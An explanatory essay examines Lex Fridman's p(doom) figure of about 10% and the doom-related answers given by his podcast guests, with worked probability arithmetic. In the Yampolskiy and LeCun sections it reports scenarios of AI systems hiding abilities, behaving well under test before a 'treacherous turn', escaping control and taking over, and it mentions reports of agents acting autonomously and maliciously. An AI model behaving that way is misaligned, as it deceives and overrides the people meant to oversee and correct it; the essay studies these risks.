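# Lex Fridman's p(doom) estimate and the answers given by his podcast guests

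## What did Lex Fridman mean by a p(doom) of about 10%?

P(doom) is AI researchers' informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe could be human extinction or an equally permanent loss, such as the collapse of civilization or of human control over the future. On his podcast in June 2025, the computer scientist Lex Fridman told Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that his own p(doom) was about 10%.

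Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to calculate such odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the figure at 10% to 20%, but has also said that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. Even a guess at p(doom) needs to specify the outcome, the time horizon and the condition it assumes.

The outcome matters because people define "doom" differently. Some count only extinction, while others add the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. A person who counts all of these must give a number at least as high as their number for extinction alone. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a listener cannot tell how much of that 25% is extinction.

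The time horizon is the period an estimate covers. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. His estimate specifies both an outcome and a period. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, and 10% over a hundred years is about 0.1% a year. Two people who both answer "10%" can therefore differ tenfold on next year's risk if one means a decade and the other a century.

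Some estimates also depend on a condition, usually that somebody builds superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses humans in practically every intellectual task. Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), gave a conditional warning in September 2026. He expects permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without better alignment, but he gave no probability that they will do so. If superintelligence is the only route to catastrophe, the overall probability is the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given that it arrives. With invented numbers, a 50% chance of arrival and a 20% chance of catastrophe afterwards give 10% overall, so the same person could truthfully answer "10%" or "20%", depending on whether the question assumes that superintelligence arrives.

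### The figure and its wording

Fridman, a research scientist at MIT, has run the Lex Fridman Podcast, originally called *The Artificial Intelligence Podcast*, since 2018. The directory Play Podcasts lists 497 episodes, most between an hour and three quarters and a little over three hours long. AI was the main subject from the start. Karpathy's *Lexicap*, a collection of machine-made transcripts, lists the first five guests as the physicist Max Tegmark, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Vladimir Vapnik. Heads of AI companies came later. Pichai appeared on episode 471, which Metacast's *#471* (2025) dates to 5 June 2025.

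Fridman gave his estimate to Sundar Pichai in an exchange that begins at about 00:44:34 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. He introduced p(doom) as another "kitchen question", the sort Google staff argue about over coffee, and called it a ridiculous concept. He defined it as the probability that "AGI and then ASI might destroy all of human civilization". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and ASI is superintelligence. Fridman said, "I would say my p(doom) is about 10%," and asked Pichai for his, but Pichai gave no number. Fridman did not say what period the 10% covered or how he arrived at it.

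Of the three things an estimate should specify, the outcome is the clearest here. The destruction of all human civilization is a strict standard, and it seems to exclude futures in which people live on comfortably with machines in charge. A year earlier, in June 2024, Fridman had suggested to the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy that most of the undesirable paths would not end in death. Humans might instead live as if in a zoo, or drugged and content. Someone who shared all of Fridman's beliefs but counted those futures as doom would have given a higher figure.

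Fridman's wording also varied. In the introduction to the Yampolskiy episode, he described p(doom) as the probability of AGI "killing all humans". In July 2025, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for the probability that human civilization destroys itself, without mentioning AI. Taken literally, only this last version would include a nuclear war unrelated to AI. His 10% estimate applies to the wording he used with Pichai.

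Fridman did not specify a time horizon for his estimate, though he spoke to Pichai of a "long-term threat". When he asked Yampolskiy a similar question in 2024, Yampolskiy asked what timeframe he had in mind, and Fridman answered, "Let's say a hundred years". He may have had roughly the same period in mind in 2025, but he came up with it on the spot, for Yampolskiy's estimate.

The condition probably makes less difference in his case. In the 2024 conversation he said it did not matter much to him whether AGI was two years away or a hundred, "because we're headed there". If he regards superintelligence as nearly certain in the long run, the conditional and overall estimates are almost the same. For example, if he gave it a 95% chance of arriving (an invented figure), an overall 10% would mean about 10.5% given that it arrives.

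### The views around the number

Fridman had quoted other people's odds on the show before. In his introduction to the June 2024 episode, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he said that the engineers he had talked to who build the leading AI systems put p(doom) at "around one to 20%". This was his impression from many technical conversations, and he gave no names, count or time horizon. Altchek reported the remark in *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us*, cautioned that the prediction varies with how one asks, and contrasted it with a figure of 5% from a study of 2,700 AI researchers.

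Fridman's 10% is close to 10.5%, the midpoint of the engineers' range of 1% to 20%, but he never said he took the midpoint as his own view. The midpoint also depends on the scale. The geometric mean, which is the middle of the range in terms of ratios, is about 4.5%. By that measure, Fridman is somewhat more worried than the middle of the group he described.

In the same episode, Fridman doubted that AI companies would easily get from a capable tool to an agent that makes its own decisions. Yampolskiy asked what probability he would put on being right, and said that even a 10% chance of error meant betting all of humanity. Fridman replied that it was "definitely not like 1 or 0%". The 10% was Yampolskiy's illustration on a different question, so it is not an early version of Fridman's p(doom).

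In the 2024 conversation, Fridman did give reasons for a figure like 10% rather than 90%. His main argument was that capabilities grow step by step. He thought engineers could learn something about what GPT-5 would be able to do from their experience with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and he could not see a single leap from a system that helps write emails to one that ends civilization. He also thought people would hand over power grids, government and the economy slowly, perhaps over one or two decades, because they would first have to trust the system. In that time, smaller accidents would show what the danger looks like, regulators would step in and engineers would build defences. He called it a "fundamental belief" that humans who face a danger can find ways to defend against it. He also doubted that a company would want to build something it could not control, since it could not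 make money from it.

Nearly all of this depends on dangerous abilities appearing early enough. If a model can acquire them partway through training, before anyone tests it, as Yampolskiy argued, the small accidents may never come, or may come too late. Fridman had little answer to danger that arrives suddenly rather than gradually. He also warned that many of his disagreements with Yampolskiy were "just playing Devil's Advocate", so one cannot treat every objection he raised as a settled opinion. His belief in human defences seems more sincere than the rest, because he returned to it with Pichai in 2025, agreeing that people pull together as a threat becomes concrete.

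In 2024 Fridman said he had seen no illustration of significant damage by intelligent AI systems, a premise that has since become dated. By September 2026 Axios was reporting cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, though it also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. By Fridman's reasoning, such incidents are warnings that should prompt defences, so they could lower his estimate if defences followed and raise it if they did not.

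In July 2025, Fridman asked Hassabis whether he worried more about humans abusing the technology or about AGI itself. Fridman said that he tended to worry more about the humans, "so the bad actors", though he added that perhaps his mind was limited. A year earlier, he had told Yampolskiy that most people want to do good, but that absolute power tests them and control of AGI would be absolute power. It is unclear whether his 10% covers human misuse, such as a terrorist group using an AI system to design a pathogen that destroys civilization. In Fridman's definition, AGI and ASI do the destroying, which suggests a system acting against its makers. If he meant only that, the 10% excludes the misuse he says worries him more, and his figure for all AI-related catastrophe should be higher.

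Listeners can also read too much into the number. Axios observed that inside AI labs, a 10% p(doom) can express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane or a drug. Fridman's use of the number is closer to the labs'. He said "about", called the concept ridiculous, and had said in 2024 that he was excited for the future and believed it would be a good one. That belief is consistent with a 10% chance of losing civilization, though such a risk is still very large.

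Fridman gave the 10% figure in June 2025. Summify's *Lex Fridman*, an episode list, shows that he recorded several more conversations on AI in 2026, including one on the state of the field in January and one on AI in mathematics in October. Between June 2025 and October 2026, AI systems became much more autonomous and much better at hacking. The figure is evidence of what he thought before those changes, so it should be quoted with its date and not as his current view.

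### Doom with AI and doom without it

Right after Pichai's answer, at 00:46:39, Fridman said people often neglect to compare the probability of doom with AI to the probability of doom without it, since humans have other ways of destroying themselves. He said AI might make people smarter and kinder to each other and ease the shortages that often lead to war, and that it could save civilization from the other threats. The following month, Hassabis told Fridman that he would be worried for humanity if nothing like AI were coming.

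Suppose, for example, that the risk of doom over the next century is 10% with advanced AI. Building AI would double the risk if it would otherwise be 5%, but cut it by a third if it would otherwise be 15%. A 10% risk could therefore count for or against building AI, depending on the risk without it, for which Fridman gave no estimate.

There is a catch. The comparison needs the total risk in a world with AI, including wars and pandemics that happen anyway, and Fridman's 10% covers only destruction by AI. Call the risk from AI *a* and the risk that remains from everything else *r*. If the two are independent, then

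total risk with AI = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

Suppose *a* is 10% and the risk without AI is 15%, the case that looked favourable. If AI reduces the other dangers from 15% to 5%, the total risk is 14.5%, barely better than having no AI. If it reduces them only to 10%, the total is 19%, which is worse. To break even, AI would have to remove nearly two thirds of the other danger. If the risk without AI is only 5%, a 10% risk from AI makes survival less likely even if AI removes every other threat. Fridman's reasoning is sound, but with his own figure for AI, it works only if the risk without AI is fairly high.

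The comparison also treats humanity as one person making one choice, when in fact a few companies decide whether to build these systems and everybody bears the risk. In 2024, Yampolskiy described this to Fridman as an experiment on 8 billion people without their consent. He added that they could not give informed consent even if they wanted to, because nobody understands what they would be agreeing to. This objection would still apply if the total risk were lower.

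Yampolskiy proposed an option between building AI now and never building it. Developers would build narrow systems for particular problems, such as protein folding, and pause work on general superintelligence until they can show that they have specific safety capabilities. He thinks the narrow systems would bring most of the benefits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that waiting cut the risk from AI to 3% while the other dangers came to 8%, because AI's help against them arrived later. The total would be about 11%, lower than either 14.5% or 15%. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone could enforce the wait, since a pause in one country does not bind others, and computing power may become cheap enough for people to train a superintelligent system on a desktop machine.

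## What did guests who study or dispute AI risk say?

Before Fridman told Pichai his own p(doom), he had asked about AI doom when talking to people who study the risk and people who think it isn't real. The three guests in this table gave clear opinions but no numbers.

| Guest | Episode date | Question as asked | Answer | Stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Verdon, physicist | 29 December 2023 | "the probability that AI eventually kills all or most humans" | Nobody can calculate it, and people who try dwell on frightening futures | None |
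| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | 7 March 2024 | Why are "AI doomers" wrong? (paraphrased) | Their scenarios rest on assumptions that are mostly false | None (Fridman asked for reasons, not odds) |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | June 2024 | "the probability that super intelligent AI will destroy all human civilization", within a hundred years | Nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, so building it ends badly | None |

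### Yampolskiy's answer

The figure for Yampolskiy in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript comes from Fridman. He says in his introduction that some people put the probability of AGI killing all humans at 70, 80 or 90%, and that Yampolskiy puts it at "99.99 and many more nines percent".

About a minute later Fridman asked Yampolskiy directly, setting the timeframe at a hundred years when Yampolskiy asked for one. Yampolskiy compared lasting control of superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers might do a good job with GPT-5, 6 and 7, but the systems would go on learning, modifying themselves and encountering malevolent people. He said humanity gets only one chance, unlike someone whose account is hacked, who can get a new password and credit card. He ended by rewording the question as the chance that people write the most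 complex software ever on the first try with no bugs, and that it stays free of bugs for a century or more. He did not answer it, and Fridman moved on to whether gradual improvement would help.

Yampolskiy gave no probability of doom in the rest of the conversation, which lasted two and a quarter hours. He did say that mathematical checking of an AI system might get to 99.9% but never to 100%, and he put the probability that we live in a simulation "pretty close" to 100%. His plainest statement about doom was that he didn't "see a good outcome long-term for humanity" if people create general superintelligences.

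This very pessimistic view differs from the figure in the introduction, partly because Yampolskiy's bad outcomes include much more than death. He distinguished existential risk, where everyone is dead, from suffering risk, where everyone wishes they were dead. He also described ikigai risk, where people survive but have nothing left to contribute. He named it after the Japanese word for having work that pays, that you are good at and that society needs. He counted the zoo-like future that Fridman raised as a bad outcome too. Someone could be nearly certain that one of these outcomes will happen but much less certain that everyone will die.

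The comparison with perpetual motion is about what must happen eventually, so it also doesn't support a limit of a hundred years. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63% over a century and 99.996% over a thousand years. To reach 99.99% within a century, the risk would have to be nearly 9% a year, starting now. When Fridman introduced the claim that AGI will destroy civilization, he used the word "eventually", which fits the argument better than the time limit he gave a minute later.

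When Fridman asked what gave him hope, Yampolskiy replied, "I could be wrong. I've been wrong before." He said this could happen if, for example, a disaster stops the development of advanced microchips, a new kind of AI avoids the problems of neural networks, or aliens deliver friendly superintelligence. If he allowed a 1% chance that his argument fails, and a 50% chance of doom in that case, his total would be 99.5%, so even a small doubt about the argument rules out the "many more nines". He also told Fridman that mathematicians have found mistakes in theorems they had accepted for hundreds of years, so it would be odd to scrutinize an argument about software and society less closely.

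### Does one error mean extinction?

Yampolskiy's pessimism grew out of his work on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program does what its designers specified. He proposed it for AI in a 2011 paper but later concluded that it could not give a permanent guarantee. The software that checks a proof needs checking itself, and so does the software that checks the checker. A system that rewrites its own code may stop matching the proof. Nobody knows how to prove things about the physical world, such as whether a person is happy. He said that more effort brings more confidence, but that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will still run into a problem.

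A century has about 3.15 billion seconds, so such a system makes *N* = 3.15 × 10¹⁸ decisions. Let the chance of an error in each decision be *ε* = 10⁻¹⁸, or one in a billion billion. If the errors are independent, then

probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−3.15) ≈ 96%.

Even a system this reliable would almost certainly make an error. It would have to be about three hundred times more reliable to bring the chance of an error below 1%.

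The 96% figure assumes that errors are independent, but software errors tend to cluster, because one bug produces the same mistake whenever the same conditions return. If the same average number of errors came in bursts of a thousand, the chance of having any would fall to about 0.3%.

The bigger gap in Yampolskiy's calculation is that it gives no value for *q*, the share of errors that kill everyone before anybody can correct them. The chance of extinction is about 1 − e^(−*Nεq*), so it depends heavily on *q*. If one error in a thousand causes extinction, the chance is again about 0.3%. If the system also makes errors a thousand times more often, the chance goes back up to 96%. As Fridman pointed out, today's software is full of bugs and "it still somehow works".

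Yampolskiy answered that the damage an AI system does grows with its capability. A program that plays tic-tac-toe can only lose a game, while a system able to affect all of humanity can fail on that scale. This shows that the worst possible error gets worse as capability grows, but not that a typical error would be that bad.

He has a better argument that doesn't depend on random errors. An attacker needs to find only one of the unlimited number of weak points that defenders have to protect. A system might also behave well under test and change its policy later, once it has learned more or gained a stronger position, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". If a superintelligent system is looking for the fatal error, *q* could be large however rare ordinary mistakes are. But this argument relies on the claim that the system would look for such an error, which needs defending,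 and the billion decisions a second hardly matter to it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on superintelligence, also stresses that humanity gets no second try. He came on the show in 2023 for episode *#368*, titled *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*. Yampolskiy thinks no amount of practice would be enough, but in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says people could probably work out how to align a superintelligence if they had unlimited time and retries. He doubts they can do it on the first critical attempt, when failure leaves nobody to learn from it.

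The difference affects what a pause could achieve. Yampolskiy told Fridman that if control is impossible, the pause he proposes becomes a permanent ban. Yudkowsky thinks a long enough delay might in principle lead to a solution, but his forecast for the world as it stands is no milder than Yampolskiy's. In Sam Harris' *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discussed why they believe superintelligent AI would necessarily end humanity. Their estimate is conditional on someone building it, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, indicates.

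### Would there be warnings?

Fridman argued that gradual progress would bring warnings, and Yampolskiy replied with a hypothetical training run. In it, developers stop training GPT-4 at about human level and start GPT-5 from there, planning to train it for nine months. It becomes superintelligent after two months. They train it for the remaining seven, and it is already dangerous by the time anyone tests it.

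Yampolskiy said he would accept that engineers can see danger coming if they could correctly list every capability of the next model before training it. This asks for too much, since engineers can foresee that a model may be able to break into computers without foreseeing that it will write Chinese poetry. They could also test the model every few weeks during training, which would deal with the nine-month example as he told it.

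Frequent tests help less with his other worry, that testers find only what they think to look for. He gave the example of a savant who can multiply 20-digit numbers in their head. You could talk to such a person and never find out unless you knew to ask. Fridman could accept that a model has hidden abilities, but struggled to believe they would be orders of magnitude greater than the visible ones. Neither of them had evidence about how large the gap could be.

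Yampolskiy also doubted that people would act on a warning if they got one. He had collected examples of AI accidents for a paper until there were too many to keep up with, and he thinks they work like vaccines, with a small dose of harm preparing people to tolerate a larger one. After an accident that kills 12 people, he said, someone will point out that smoking kills more, and the research will continue. Fridman thought people might weigh deaths from automated planes or cars against the benefits, but he expected a different reaction if an AI system murdered someone.

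Testing Yampolskiy's two replies requires different evidence for each. A long record of minor incidents would count against a danger that appears without warning, but it is what he would expect if accidents make people complacent. Testing the complacency claim would mean checking whether developers and governments changed course after the incidents. Fridman's optimism is justified only if warnings come and people respond to them.

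Max Tegmark returned to the show in 2023, recording the episode a few hours before the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt to training models more sophisticated than GPT-4. According to *The case for halting AI development*, a summary of the conversation, he thought AGI would arrive much sooner than most safety researchers expected. Training a model on a task as simple as predicting the next word had produced surprisingly general behaviour, and tiny improvements to inefficient models were bringing outsized gains. He did not see safety research keeping pace, and he regarded a coordinated global pause as the only chance to make the necessary changes.

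Yampolskiy told Fridman that the mismatch exists because ten times as much computing power produces a better model, but giving a safety organization ten times as much money does not produce ten times as much safety. If he is right, even a warning that came years ahead might be too late.

### Verdon's chain of steps

Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology and the economy to grow as fast as possible. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he calls p(doom) a sloppy calculation and says, "I don't have a p(doom)".

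One of his reasons is that small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so nobody can predict the details far into the future. He said anyone who could would be very rich from trading stocks. He also thinks evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening futures. An honest estimate would have to cover all possible futures, and there are far too many to sample.

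Verdon's point about bias is fair, and it should make people wary of a number based on how easily they can picture disaster. But chaos doesn't rule out broad forecasts. Someone in London can say that a day next July will probably be warmer than one in January, even though nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day that month. Verdon makes broad forecasts himself, and if chaos rules out estimates of doom, it should rule out his forecasts too. He told Fridman that the most likely future is one in which humans augment themselves with AI, and that a concentration of AI power in a few hands is much more likely than science-fiction scenarios.

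His more useful challenge is to ask "AI doomers" to trace the chain of events that would lead to doom and give a probability for each step. He says that very often one of the steps turns out to be highly unlikely or physically impossible. Even without such a step, the overall probability shrinks quickly as the steps multiply. Suppose doom needs five things to happen: someone builds superintelligence, it acquires harmful goals, its makers fail to notice, it escapes their control, and nobody manages to stop it. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

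But these steps are not independent. A system clever enough to hide its goals is also more likely to escape, and harder to stop once it has. Each probability should therefore assume that the earlier steps have happened. If the first step has a 50% chance and each later one has a 90% chance given those before it, the chance that all of them happen is 33%. Considered separately, each step could still have a 50% chance.

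There may also be many routes to catastrophe. Yampolskiy mentioned nanotechnology, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons, and expects a superintelligence to come up with something new. Ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance, would give a total chance of about 26%. But the routes share steps, so they aren't independent. If every route begins with someone building superintelligence, the total can't exceed the chance of that happening.

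Yampolskiy would probably refuse to draw the chain. When Fridman asked how AI might kill everyone, Yampolskiy said the question was really how he himself would do it. Squirrels planning to kill humans would never think of the methods humans have. A beginner who knows that a chess grandmaster is trying to win can expect to lose without predicting a single move. But whether an AI would be trying to defeat us is one of the steps in dispute, so Verdon is entitled to ask for a probability there, even if nobody can describe the weapon.

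Verdon and Yampolskiy both multiply probabilities, but Verdon lists what must go wrong for humanity to die, while Yampolskiy lists what must go right, for a century or more, for it to survive. If there are five safeguards, each with an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance of doom is 3% if any one of them is enough to prevent disaster and 97% if all five are needed. The two guests disagree mostly about which of these cases is closer to reality, and more careful multiplication will not settle that.

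Fridman did not address the arithmetic but said one could still estimate p(doom) in a philosophical sense, by looking at human nature and at how powerful technologies have hurt people. He compared this to the way the American founders thought carefully about how power corrupts before they designed a government.

### LeCun's case against the doomers

LeCun believes humanity has plenty of safeguards and time to repair them. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he rejects the idea that superintelligence will arrive in a single event, when someone discovers a secret and switches on a machine. He expects developers to first build something about as smart as a cat, then improve it and its guardrails together. He says many groups will be doing this at once, and if one system goes rogue, people can use the good ones against it. He calls the idea that a slight mistake would kill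 everyone "ridiculous".

He compares AI to the jet engine, which engineers made safe without finding a general principle for doing so. They refined the design over decades until a two-engine plane could carry people halfway around the world. This is a good answer to Yampolskiy's demand for perfection, since nobody has proved that a jet engine will never fail. But refining a design this way requires surviving its failures. An engine failure can kill hundreds of people, after which investigators examine the wreckage and engineers change the design. An AI system might also behave differently when it is being tested, which a jet engine doesn't do.

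LeCun also denied that intelligence makes a system want to take over. He said the desire to dominate is found in social species such as humans, baboons and wolves, but not in orangutans, which are almost as smart as humans. He argued that AI systems would have this desire only if someone built it in, and that their makers have every reason to make them obedient instead.

A possible reply comes from Yampolskiy's conversation with Fridman, in which he imagined a system whose job is to make sure the interview gets recorded. A second camera would make success more certain, and a third more certain still, so the system would eventually turn the whole world into cameras. It would take over without any urge to dominate anyone. Fridman objected that a system with enough self-doubt would notice that it had too many cameras, and Yampolskiy agreed that it depends on how much the system values the recording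 relative to not destroying the universe. So the danger could arise without a drive like a baboon's, but only if designers got that balance badly wrong and failed to correct it.

LeCun agreed with critics that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, "are not controllable". His reassurance depended on a different design he calls objective-driven AI, in which a system finds its answers by optimizing a goal that includes guardrails such as obeying humans. In March 2024 he thought it would take at least a decade, and probably much more, to get all the parts of human-level AI working together. Language models have since become much more capable and autonomous, and his argument is less reassuring if they develop dangerous abilities before his alternative is ready. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and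 Manyika, 2026).

When Fridman later asked Yampolskiy about LeCun's view that people build AI and therefore control the risks, Yampolskiy said that this was true of older, hand-written programs. He said developers now grow a model from data and computing power, like watering a plant, and then spend years finding out what it can do. Yampolskiy and LeCun also disagreed about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. LeCun wants them because they prevent what he considers by far the biggest danger, a few companies controlling everyone's information. Yampolskiy thinks that releasing AI systems openly once they become agents means handing weapons to psychopaths.

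Verdon shares LeCun's fear. In his "darkest timeline", a few companies and the government keep AI for themselves and use it to rule. Fridman's question didn't cover this future, because he asked only about AI killing all or most humans. Many researchers would count such a regime as an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever, and by that definition even Verdon takes the possibility of doom seriously.

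## What did the heads of AI companies say?

Fridman has also interviewed the heads of companies that build or supply AI systems. None of the four answers in this table contains a probability of doom.

| Guest | Episode date | Question as asked | Answer | Stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 25 March 2023 | How far do you disagree with Yudkowsky that AI will likely kill all humans? (paraphrased) | There is "some chance of that", and people must take it seriously to solve it | None |
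| Sundar Pichai, Google | 5 June 2025 | "what would your p(doom) be?" | If the risk is high, humanity will unite to reduce it | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | "what's your P-Doom?" | "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", but a number would be falsely precise | None |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 23 March 2026 | What gives you hope about the future of humanity? (paraphrased) | People are kind, and the end of disease is a reasonable thing to expect | None |

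### Altman, Huang and figures from elsewhere

Altman came on the show less than two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He told Fridman that if people didn't treat the danger as potentially real, they wouldn't put enough effort into solving it. He recommended a post by Yudkowsky on why alignment is hard, which he considered well reasoned, though he disagreed with a lot of it. He thought much of the early safety work was out of date because it came before anyone believed in deep learning or large language models. His method was to release systems early, learn from them and limit the number of problems people have to get right on the first try.

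That method needs time between one system and the next. Fridman asked Altman to choose between a takeoff (the jump from AGI to something far more capable) that starts next year and one that starts in twenty years, and between a fast takeoff and a slow one. Both men thought a slow takeoff that starts soon was safest. Altman said he was "very afraid of the fast takeoffs", so his "some chance" presumably depends a good deal on speed. At the time he worried about disinformation or economic shocks on a scale nobody was ready for, neither of which requires superintelligence. When he returned in March 2024, he expected the road to AGI to be a "giant power struggle", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*.

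Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, makes the chips that many AI developers use. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman asked how long it would be before an AI system could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He meant something modest, such as an app that sells to a few billion people for 50 cents and soon goes out of business. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Fridman did not ask about p(doom) in the last forty minutes of the conversation, which covered jobs, consciousness and Huang's mortality.

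Four months later, in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), Huang called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". He has a commercial reason to want fewer restrictions on AI, but Amodei also sells AI and is far more worried. Amodei gave his 25% figure to Axios in September 2025, ten months after appearing on Fridman's show.

Musk's usual figure, "as high as 20%", also has no clear link to the podcast. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) credits a remark by Pichai to Fridman's show but doesn't do the same for Musk's number. It also quotes Musk as saying in July 2025 that AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

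Two other technology executives were less worried. Obsolete's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* records that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told Fridman in December 2023 that he was "very optimistic" about AI. In 2018 he had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, a guest in 2023, said outside the podcast in April 2024 that nothing Meta or others would work on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. Because his statement covered only one year, it is consistent with almost any p(doom) over a century.

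### Pichai's answer

After Fridman gave his own 10%, Pichai said he had always been excited about AI but had also always felt that people must work very hard to make it turn out well. He confirmed that people at Google sometimes discussed p(doom). He said a large organization can achieve almost anything if its incentives are aligned, but it is very hard to organize all of humanity that way. He added that if p(doom) is actually high, at some point everyone will want to prevent doom, and people will make more progress against it. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk. He said he was optimistic and had a lot of faith in humanity rising to meet the moment. Fridman called this "really, really well put" and did not press him for a number.

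Pichai also commented on the size of the risk, but the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript has two versions of his comment with nearly opposite meanings. In the clip that opens the episode, at 00:01:38, he says he is optimistic, "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In the main conversation, at about 00:46, the transcript omits "but that doesn't mean", so he is recorded as saying that he thinks the risk is pretty high.

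He probably did say the missing words. The official transcript comes with a warning that it may have errors, and two other transcripts, from the transcription company Speak and the interview archive CEOInterviews.AI, have "but that doesn't mean" in the main conversation too.

Taken literally, however, the longer version is odd. Nobody would assume that an optimist thinks the risk is high, so Pichai had no reason to deny it. The natural ending would be "that doesn't mean the risk is low". His next words were "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", and the "but" makes sense only if he had just said something worrying. Most likely he abandoned one sentence after "mean" and began another with "I think". If so, the main transcript removed a false start and kept his meaning. A clear pause after "mean" in the recording would support this reading. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) replaced the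 disputed words with an ellipsis and presented the remark as a concession that the risk is high.

Even then, "pretty high" could mean 5% to one listener and 50% to another.

### Would a high risk correct itself?

Pichai can consistently call the risk high and be optimistic, because he is talking about two probabilities. Let *u* be the underlying risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe if people do no more about it than they do now. Let *s* be the share of that risk that a united humanity would remove. The risk that remains is

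*p* = *u*(1 − *s*).

Fridman asked for the chance that doom actually happens. Pichai claims that the risk would be high if people did nothing, but that the actual chance is lower because their response would greatly reduce it. But when he says that people will unite "if p(doom) is actually high", he is using p(doom) to mean the risk without that response. Someone whose estimate of 30% already accounts for the likely response has no reason to lower it on being told that people will respond.

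A simple model shows how strong the correction could be. Suppose people try harder the more risk they think remains, so that *s* = 4*p* (an invented rule). Then

*p* = *u* / (1 + 4*u*).

An underlying risk of 50% falls to about 17%, and one of 80% falls to 19%. The extra 30 points of underlying risk add only about two points to the final risk, which is the effect Pichai has in mind. But the final risk never reaches zero, and it still rises with the underlying risk. The effort is driven by fear, so it would fade if the fear went away.

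People also respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real risk. If they think the remaining risk is a tenth of its true size, the same 50% falls only to about 42%. Huang and Amodei are both well informed about AI, yet they perceive very different risks. Pichai said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "The biggest risk could be missing out", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025). On the Hard Fork podcast in 2023, he made a safer version of his argument, one that doesn't require anyone to wait until the danger is high. He said that people get things wrong by not worrying about them, and that he took hope from how many were already worried.

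People can perceive the risk correctly only if there are visible signs of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that nearly all the AI leaders it asks in private say their greatest worry is a killer pathogen that spreads "too silently, widely and quickly to stop". Axios calls this plausible but not likely. Such a pathogen might give no clear warning before the catastrophe. Suppose half of the 50% underlying risk comes from dangers that give no warning, and people prevent two thirds of the rest. The final risk is then 33%, about twice what it would be if every danger gave a warning.

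People also need enough time to act on a warning. Pichai told Fridman that he expected AGI slightly after 2030, and that by 2030, about five years after the interview, the world would be dealing with the good and bad consequences of AI "in a big way". PPC Land (2025), a trade publication that covered the interview, points out that countries usually take years to negotiate international institutions, so they would have to start well before they needed them.

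PPC Land also supports Pichai with historical examples he did not mention, including the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the fast development of COVID-19 vaccines, and the arms control treaties that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. These show that rivals can cooperate when they are frightened enough. But in each case the rivals had already seen damage or a near miss. Scientists had measured the loss of ozone, the virus was killing people, and two superpowers had come close to nuclear war.

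Cooperation between rivals may be the hardest part. Two companies that both believe the risk is high may each conclude that slowing down alone would only give the lead to a less careful competitor, so they could race faster because they share the same fear. An agreement would solve this if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. By Patel's account, they still agree that civilization needs a plan, and that antagonizing China is a mistake if the plan will require a global treaty.

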